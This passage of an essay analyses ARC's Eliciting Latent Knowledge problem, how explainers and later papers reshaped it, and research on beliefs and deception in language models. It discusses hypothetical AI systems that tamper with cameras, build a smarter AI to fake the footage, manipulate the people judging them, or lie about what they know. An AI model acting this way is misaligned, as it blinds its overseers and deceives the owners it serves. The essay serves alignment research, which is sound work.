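They consider plans that permanently tamper with every sensor, so that the owner sees what the sensors would have shown if the AI had done nothing. As in Wentworth's example of a screen over the camera, an efficient predictor could stop tracking the real diamond and use the same variable for the simulated one. A direct translator would read that variable and output that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief had taken it.

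The owner can instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to know this, because otherwise it couldn't safely drop the real diamond. But another plan might build a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can tell that the footage will look normal without knowing how the second AI will make it so, just as a chess player can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. The owner then has to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Shimi worried that there might be many more cases like this, each needing another question.

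By the seven criteria, the false answer about the diamond isn't a failure of ELK, even though the owner has lost the diamond. The diamond's location no longer affects how well the predictor does, so its calculations don't have to track that location.

One commenter replied that an AI can't exploit facts it doesn't know, and asked how these stories could end in disaster. Shimi answered that the part of the system that plans might know what the predictor doesn't. The commenter had pictured a single network whose shared layers feed a predictor, a planner and a reporter, so that the reporter could use nearly everything the planner knows. Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply there, and that he had shown a difficulty only for reporters without access to the planner. This reasoning doesn't cover plans found by blind search, as they may be in the SmartVault, because such a search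 can come across a plan that gets a false "yes" without any secret knowledge.

### Whether narrow answers are enough

Jonathan Uesato, writing in January 2022, warned against assuming that correct answers to narrow questions would protect people from subtle manipulation. He thought the report's appendices had mostly made the point already, but that it deserved more attention. Let f be the predictor, s the present situation and a a sequence of actions. A person gives the predicted future a score r:

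r = H(f(s, a))

The scheme depends on whose judgment H represents. The report's example is an advertisement that makes people obsessed with paperclips. People today can reject this future, but the people living in it would be delighted. Having a reporter truthfully confirm that the cameras work and everyone is healthy wouldn't help if the AI's reward came from the people it had manipulated.

Uesato thought developers could drift into this mistake even if they meant to use judgments made in advance. A future with unfamiliar technologies and social norms might confuse people today, so they might just ask whether the people in it seem happy, or rely on reports those people had written. In both cases, manipulated people would again be deciding what counts as good.

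A commenter defending the scheme thought the necessary judgments would be much like the ones people already make about tomorrow. Someone in 2028 can approve of 2029, and someone in 2029 can then judge 2030, so nobody today has to judge life in 2030. The commenter found this a bit scary, but not really worse than people choosing their own way a year at a time, as they already do. This is a fair defence of the chain of delegates, but it relies on people judging well, which no reporter can guarantee.

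In April 2022, Sam Marks, who had won a prize for his continuity proposal, questioned the idea that ELK could only be a stopgap. He reasoned that an AI that predicts people very well probably has a model of what they value. If ELK could extract that model, developers could turn it into a goal and train another AI to pursue it.

Marks didn't expect this to work, because human values are far more complex and vague than the location of a diamond. He also acknowledged that people may have no coherent values, or may not reveal them through their behaviour. So "What do people really want?" may fail the first of the seven criteria. But he argued that ELK can succeed to different degrees. The more questions a reporter can answer honestly, the closer developers may get to a suitable goal.

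The strongest objection in the comments was that giving an AI the right reward doesn't ensure it will pursue the right goal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. Marks agreed and limited his claim to outer alignment, the problem of specifying a goal that reflects what people want.

### Whether language models have beliefs to read

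Researchers have since looked for beliefs in real language models. They often use a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, to tell statements the model treats as true from ones it treats as false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two existing methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued, on conceptual grounds, that these methods probably wouldn't find language models' beliefs even if the models had them.

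*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), by the same two authors, proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy (it tracks the truth where the model has good information), coherence (it fits with the model's other beliefs), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (it affects what the model does). Accuracy and use correspond roughly to the sixth criterion on ARC's list. Coherence and uniformity go beyond that list, which concerns one fact at a time and doesn't require the model's beliefs to fit together.

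Beliefs can also change with the prompt. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this claim. They then gave it roles from MASK, an honesty test that often places models in invented scenarios. In one, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. But when they told Gemini to stop playing these roles, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. They concluded that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen, even though it says something else in other conversations.

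*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to make the same distinction between a model that only plays a role and one that has adopted the role's beliefs.

Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a system can have a belief without any single internal representation of it. Their example is an enormous table that stores a reply to every question. Some of the replies might look deceptive, but nobody could find a common pattern of deception inside the table.

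Their definition works best when someone already knows what the system wants. A hungry animal's movements show where it thinks the food is. A language model's drives, if it has any, are much less clear, so people often have to guess its goals and beliefs together. The SmartVault avoids some of this difficulty because its designers know they trained the predictor to forecast footage.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a similar definition into a test. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they prompted the models in 16 ways, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they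 had held back. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule was

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β describe how the model responds to that prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder concluded that, at least in settings like these, it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs.

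The test also requires a model to become more willing to act on a claim as its belief in that claim grows. Wilder explained in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could account for any behaviour.

But a human simulator could do well on this test. If someone asked it about a stolen diamond in 16 ways, it would consistently answer like a person who thinks the diamond is safe, and a single number could predict all its answers. That number would describe the belief the simulator expresses, even though the predictor's state contained the evidence of the theft. A test based only on answers can't distinguish that belief from the predictor's knowledge, so ARC's criteria also refer to the computation behind the answers.

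"The model" may also have more than one set of beliefs. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, then had several copies continue from the same point and compared their beliefs. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so what one copy believes during a conversation may differ from what the underlying model believes.

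## How the short versions differ from the report, and whether they changed the problem

Marius Hobbhahn's June 2022 summary follows the ELK report more closely than the other short versions. It covers the builder and breaker game, the worst-case standard and all eight strategies that come after the baseline. Hobbhahn left out the Bayes nets and the discussion of learned optimization, and said so each time. He also tightened the limit on computation slightly. Christiano and colleagues allow a solution to use a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark, while Hobbhahn's version allows no extra.

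Hobbhahn's introduction makes the goal sound larger than it was. He wants a model to report its "true beliefs" without being asked, as if it had drunk a "truth serum". In one of his examples, an assistant designs a state's education policy, volunteers the caveats and recommends a policy only if it is convinced that the policy is the best one. ARC's reporter only has to answer clear questions, such as whether someone has covered a camera. Which education policy is best depends partly on what people value, so a wrong answer to that question would make a poor counterexample. He states the narrower requirement correctly a few paragraphs later.

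### Details that change in Hobbhahn's summary

Several smaller differences would mislead a reader who wanted to build a new proposal. They matter more because AISafety.info, a volunteer-run site that answers questions about AI risk, refers readers of its entry *What is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?* to this summary for the strategies and contest results.

ARC wanted to penalise a reporter for using "downstream" variables, the ones the predictor computes late. Hobbhahn explains this correctly in his summary of the report, but in his account of the prize entries he suggests making the reporter rely less on the observations and more on "downstream" variables. No variable is further downstream than the predicted observations, so a reporter can't do both.

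Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor registers the theft after 40 steps and finishes the video after 100. ARC's penalty counts 40 steps against the direct translator and 100 against the human simulator. A rule that rewarded later variables would instead favour the human simulator.

Hobbhahn also reverses the counterexample to the penalty on computation time. ARC worried that the inferences in the training questions might be too easy. Hobbhahn instead blames very hard problems, such as deciphering an encrypted message, and thinks that simulating a person would take less computation on those problems. A reader who accepted this would remove the hard inferences from the training data, whereas ARC wanted to add more of them, as long as the predictor had already made them.

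In Sam Marks's continuity strategy, the camera stays the same and the robber puts up the screen faster on each attempt, while Hobbhahn keeps the robbery the same and varies how many frames the camera records. Hobbhahn's version still separates the two reporters, since only the human simulator changes its answer when the camera misses the screen. But a developer who can record the same theft at a higher frame rate has a better sensor, and can use the extra frames to label the other footage correctly. This would be a way to collect better data, which Marks's strategy doesn't require.

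In two of the prize strategies, Hobbhahn also attributes to the reporter what ARC attributed to the predictor. ARC objected to the continuity penalty because the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, while Hobbhahn writes that the reporter might. In the strategy that trains a sequence of reporters, the problem ARC describes arises when a predictor acquires a whole new way of predicting. Hobbhahn's example instead has a small reporter that represents the world as objects, a larger one that represents it as atoms and a still larger one that represents it as strings.

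These swaps make the problems look easier to fix. Developers design the reporter, so they could try a smoother design or make it grow more gradually, but they mostly have to accept the predictor as it is.

The reader who got stuck on imitative generalization asked which model the technique was supposed to change. In the report, the technique searches for changes to the human Bayes net. Hobbhahn writes that it proposes changes to the AI's model, but in his next paragraph he describes it as improving the human one.

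Hobbhahn's account of Abram Demski's strategy leaves out the test, in which a person checks whether the reporter's other answers fit the changed one. He writes that a reporter whose answer changes has to be the direct translator. But the strategy searches for a change that produces a new answer, so a human simulator would also pass by that rule.

Someone who learned about ELK from this summary would understand why a human simulator is dangerous and why ARC wants a method that never fails. They would understand less about why particular fixes fail, which is what contest entrants most needed to know.

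### Changes to the AI in the story

A second AISafety.info entry, *How is the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trying to solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?*, gets part of the basic problem wrong. It describes the predictor as an agent that predicts the world and then acts. According to the entry, training the reporter on human labels gives the predictor an incentive to model what people would believe.

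The labels train the reporter. Developers can finish training the predictor before they train a reporter and still end up with a human simulator, so keeping the labels away from the predictor doesn't solve the problem. A reader of this answer might think it does, on the assumption that the labels spoil the predictor's forecasts. The mistake is understandable, because the reporter is a second output attached to the same network, and the labels could change the predictor too if developers let training adjust the layers that both parts share. ARC's counterexample doesn't depend on the predictor changing in this way.

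The same answer suggests using the reporter to find deceptive thoughts in the predictor and train them away, or to stop training if any appear. *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes ARC's main plan as helping people judge the actions an AI proposes. Christiano and colleagues expected similar techniques to help against a deceptive AI too, but they wrote that someone who learned that the camera was showing a false image wouldn't need to know "anything else about the AI's mental state".

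In *A bite-sized introduction to ELK*, Luk27182 describes the goal as knowing when an AI is lying about what it believes. The SmartVault AI in this version may report that the diamond is safe when it knows otherwise. ARC's predictor, by contrast, makes no claims about the diamond and only outputs video that accurately forecasts what the camera will show.

This changes the argument for penalising downstream variables. Luk27182 supposes that a dishonest AI's picture of the world "flips" into a lie near the end of its calculations, so an honest reporter should read the earlier parts. ARC's predictor doesn't need to switch from truth to lies, because the theft comes earlier in its calculations than the finished video.

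Luk27182's counterexample is accurate and easier to remember than ARC's. A thief covers the camera with a painting, stops to tie a shoelace and only then takes the diamond. A reporter trained to save computation can answer while the thief is still tying the shoelace, because it can already predict what people will believe. But he proposes a "complexity" penalty to keep computation low, which combines two things ARC treats separately, complexity and computation time.

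Scott Alexander made a larger change in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He replaced the predictor and the search with an agent that learns from reward. Its trainers run millions of simulated robberies, pressing one lever when they see the diamond and another when they don't. The agent earns the same reward for stopping a thief as for helping one tape a photo of the diamond over the camera lens.

ARC would accept this change, since Christiano and colleagues wrote in a note that their problem statement carries over "almost verbatim" to agents of this kind. But the change weakens the argument that the AI knows about the theft, because that argument relied on the predictor's accurate forecasts. Alexander's agent could find a trick by trying its controls at random and keep using it because it was rewarded, without working out what happened to the diamond.

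Alexander describes three of the report's eight strategies. He skips the one in which AI assistants help people do science, which fails only because it would take too much computation, so his readers don't learn about the limit on computation. He also makes one of ARC's penalties look weaker than it is. A reporter could avoid the penalty for working with many predictors by memorising its own predictor. Alexander says this reporter would even do better under a complexity penalty, but in ARC's account the memorised information counts against it.

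Alexander's one example from the contest is the compression strategy, which ARC described as a way to favour honest answers. In his version, developers compress the AI's internal state until a known human simulator can no longer answer certain questions about it. If the reporter still can, they know it is honest. That would be a test for honesty, a much stronger claim than ARC made.

Fabien Roger's explainer makes failure sound more probable than ARC's report does. He wrote that simply training an AI to answer people's questions would be "very likely to fail catastrophically" once the AI exceeded human abilities, while ARC argued only that it might fail. Experiments in which nothing goes wrong could reasonably reassure a reader who expects failure to be likely, but they would not affect ARC's worst-case argument.

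In *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies*, Alexandre Variengien takes care not to make the AI a liar; Cerberus cares only about cookies and has no wish to deceive the king. But the story differs from the report on why science doesn't solve the problem. When King Croesus proposes to bring in experts and consult the best libraries, Lydia, who plays the breaker, replies that Cerberus might turn the gold into a worthless foam through a reaction that no human could ever understand. In the report, people might understand the reaction eventually, but that would take too much computation. The story replaces this limit on computation with a limit on human understanding, which is a stronger claim than ARC had argued for.

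### Which conditions the short versions keep

Some texts give little more than a definition. LessWrong's tag page for ELK and AISafety.info's first entry both use the report's opening paragraphs word for word. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the language model research group EleutherAI, credits ARC with identifying the problem and describes it as the lack of a surefire way to learn what a model believes, even when the model knows things that people don't.

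Zeyu Qin's *A personal explanation of ELK concept and task* gives an "original statement" of ELK that differs from ARC's. Qin asks for a reporter that honestly explains a model's internal mechanism on a given task. ARC wanted to know where the diamond was, and didn't need the reporter to explain how the predictor had computed this.

The table shows whether each of ten texts includes six points from the report. "Yes" means the text states the point, even if it doesn't use ARC's name for it. "Partly" means it implies the point or gives only some of it. The last column shows whether the text separates the part that answers questions from the model whose knowledge that part reports.

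| Text | Worst case | Cost limit | Narrow scope | Human simulator | Ontology mismatch | Predictor and reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Astral Codex Ten | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roger | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| *A bite-sized introduction to ELK* | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
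| AISafety.info, on ARC's approach | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| *A personal explanation of ELK concept and task* | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AISafety.info, definition | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LessWrong's tag page | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| EleutherAI's project page | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Hobbhahn's summary is the only one that states all six points, but it also has the most mistakes in its details, partly because it attempts much more. For example, it covers the penalty on computation time, which some other texts never mention, but gets the counterexample backwards.

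The separate reporter appears in six of the ten texts and the human simulator in five. The worst-case standard and ontology mismatch each appear in three. Only Hobbhahn states the limit on cost or gives the narrow scope in full.

The order of the report may explain some of this. The report introduces the reporter on page 9 and the human simulator on pages 18 and 19, but doesn't set out the narrow scope until page 23 or the limit on cost until page 32. Many readers probably never got that far. One person who reviewed the report favourably admitted to giving up after the first few pages, which may have been far enough to reach the worst-case standard on page 6.

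But ontology mismatch comes later still, on page 34, and the short versions preserve it better than they do the limit on cost, perhaps because it is easier to turn into a story. Variengien imagines a dog that understands the world through smells and has to translate hundreds of them to say whether the gold is real. The limit on cost depends on an argument about what other developers will do, and none of these stories includes another developer.

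Leaving out a condition isn't always a fault. sudo wrote *The ELK Framing I've Used* for people who already knew the report and didn't need it repeated. The definitions on LessWrong and AISafety.info appear with links to the original, so their readers get an incomplete account only if they don't follow them.

### How later papers define ELK

A definition of one or two sentences can't include all six conditions, so it is fairest to compare it with the report's own short statement of the problem. In that statement, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The problem is how to train the model to report what it knows about events off screen.

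The report's opening statement contains none of the six points in the previous table. It doesn't mention a separate reporter, because the prediction model itself is supposed to report. So a later definition that omits all six points hasn't dropped any that were in the opening. Any change must be in what the model does and what researchers are supposed to do about it.

| Date | Text | What ELK asks for |
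|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Christiano and colleagues | Train a predictor to report events that the cameras don't show |
| January 2022 | Karnofsky | Get an AI to tell the truth about whether a robber took the diamond |
| December 2022 | *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* | Identify what an AI knows when it chooses its outputs for another purpose |
| December 2023 | *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) | Find patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world |
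| March 2026 | *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) | Find patterns in a model's activations that track the truth |
| May 2026 | *MechELK* (2026) | Locate, verify and elicit knowledge inside a language model |
| August 2026 | *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | Extract a model's knowledge when its outputs give incomplete information |

The three papers from 2026 all discuss ELK by name, but they aren't a random sample of the research, so they can show that a definition is in use but not how common it is. The entry for *MechELK* gives the aim stated in the paper's conclusion, and the others are definitions. The earlier texts show when each wording appeared.

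In 2021, the reporter was meant to expose plans that fooled the people judging them. The three definitions from 2026 don't mention a camera, a planner or a search for actions that look good. In them, a model contains knowledge that its output doesn't reveal, and researchers want to extract it. They could want this for many reasons, including curiosity about what a model has learned.

The task has also changed from training to searching. ARC's builder tries to find a way to train a reporter to answer honestly. In the 2023 paper and *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, the researchers search a model's activations for a pattern that matches the truth. EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time* briefly describes the group's ELK project, which similarly aims to elicit knowledge "inside the model's activations".

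The main difficulty remains when the job changes. If a model predicts people well, some pattern in its activations will probably track what people believe. That pattern will match the one that tracks the truth on every question people can answer correctly. Choosing between the two patterns is the same problem as choosing between the two reporters. Someone who knew only the newer definition would have to work this out for themselves.

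The 2023 definition does keep some of the original problem, because it singles out cases that are hard to verify and in which the model's output can't be trusted. To study such cases, the researchers made twelve datasets and a set of "quirky" language models, fine-tuned to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appears. They then tested whether a linear probe, a very simple kind of probe, could still recover the right answer. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* reports that these probes, when applied to the middle layers, often found knowledge that didn't depend on the model's final output.

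This is a real test of whether a model can contain the right answer while giving the wrong one. It also shows why an experiment might leave out ARC's conditions. The researchers have to know the right answers to score the probe, so the questions are already in human concepts and an ontology mismatch is unlikely to arise. A linear probe takes so little computation that they don't need to discuss it. Results from a particular set of models can't establish that the method would work on every possible model.

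*MechELK* does more than look for a pattern. It locates a candidate in the activations, verifies it, and then uses it to elicit the knowledge. Its tools include activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal state and see what changes. A "Causal Knowledge Score" is meant to separate knowledge from accidental correlation, and it produced 34% fewer false positives than direct probing. ARC's informal criteria similarly included whether a feature of the AI's calculations helps it do its task. So the paper is further from the SmartVault than most of the explainers, but closer to ARC's idea of what it means for a model to know something.

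Of the three papers from 2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the most of ARC's vocabulary. It credits the definition to Christiano and colleagues and explains the direct translator and the human simulator, but its proposal is quite different from theirs. Developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality and tell it the quality each time. At deployment, they ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. They hope to elicit the model's knowledge of what such an evaluator would want.

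Other recent work still uses "eliciting latent knowledge" in a sense closer to the 2021 problem. Friedl and colleagues, for example, ask what a training strategy can guarantee.

### What might explain the change

The simplest explanation for the missing conditions is that LessWrong and AISafety.info both reproduced the report's opening, which mentions neither the worst case nor the limit on cost. The outline on the report's next page does mention the worst case. A later copy of the LessWrong page still has the same text as before. Anyone who started from either page could miss both conditions, even though nobody had summarised the report badly.

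The newer definitions add material that wasn't copied from the report's opening. The opening is about how to train a predictor and doesn't mention finding patterns in activations. It also includes the cameras and the planner, which the later papers dropped.

Language models better explain those changes. In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method called contrast-consistent search, which searches a model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers could run it on models they already had. On its project page, EleutherAI describes its work as building on this method.

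*Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, written that month, explains ELK entirely through language models, without the report's vault example. A language model will deny a fact it knows if the denial is the more probable continuation. In the extreme case, it might insist in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish. This is a clear example of knowledge that doesn't reach the output.

Attention moved quickly, judging by the posts on LessWrong's ELK tag page. The post announcing the new method appeared on 14 December 2022, exactly a year after the ELK report. The page lists 52 posts from before that day, and 38 of them have "ELK" or "eliciting latent knowledge" in the title. Of the 48 listed from that day on, only 5 do, while 11 name the new paper or its method. Forum users choose the tags, so these counts leave out any posts about ELK that nobody tagged.

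But ARC was changing direction at almost the same time. On 25 November 2022, it published a post on ELK and mechanistic anomaly detection, a way of noticing when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. On 1 December, it published another post, about finding gliders in the Game of Life. Introducing it, ARC described its current approach to ELK as searching for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output. By then the contest had been over for nine months, and the people who had set the original conditions were working on a different form of the problem.

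These two changes came within three weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. They may also have reinforced each other. Once ARC stopped asking for worst-case proposals, newcomers had less reason to learn its rules, and they could instead work on a method that ran on real models.

The dates are more useful for tracing the idea that ELK is about making an AI tell the truth. Karnofsky described it this way in January 2022, within a month of the report. Alexander's July essay began with GPT-3, and Luk27182 wrote about lying in September. All three came before contrast-consistent search and ARC's change of direction, so neither can have started this description. Language models in general may still have encouraged it, since the researcher in Alexander's opening was already trying to stop them from repeating superstitions.

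It is harder to say whether the explainers influenced the later papers. None of the definitions in the table uses Hobbhahn's truth serum or Variengien's three heads. The closest match is between two research papers. The 2023 paper looks for patterns that "robustly track the true state of the world", and *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* looks for patterns that "reliably track the truth". The second paper also discusses the quirky models, so its definition probably came from that line of research, although it credits the idea to Burns and colleagues.

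The citations fit this account. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* cites the language-model work for its definition and leaves out the human simulator, while *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites the original report and keeps both reporters. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern. An author may also have learned about ELK from an explainer and then cited a research paper, and the text would not show it.

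Readers could misunderstand the problem from the full report too. One contest entrant, who was in Berkeley during the contest, later listed questions people there were asking about the report. They wanted to know whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor was supposed to come from and whether the reporter would also have to be superintelligent. The entrant thought ARC should have explained more about its assumptions and how ELK fitted into a larger plan.

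A larger comparison could separate some of these causes. If papers that cite only the language-model work drop the human simulator while papers that cite the report keep it, the change probably spread through research papers. If both groups drop it equally often, their subject or the shortness of a definition is a more likely cause. Even then, the citations wouldn't show how many authors first learned of the problem from Hobbhahn, Alexander or a tag page.
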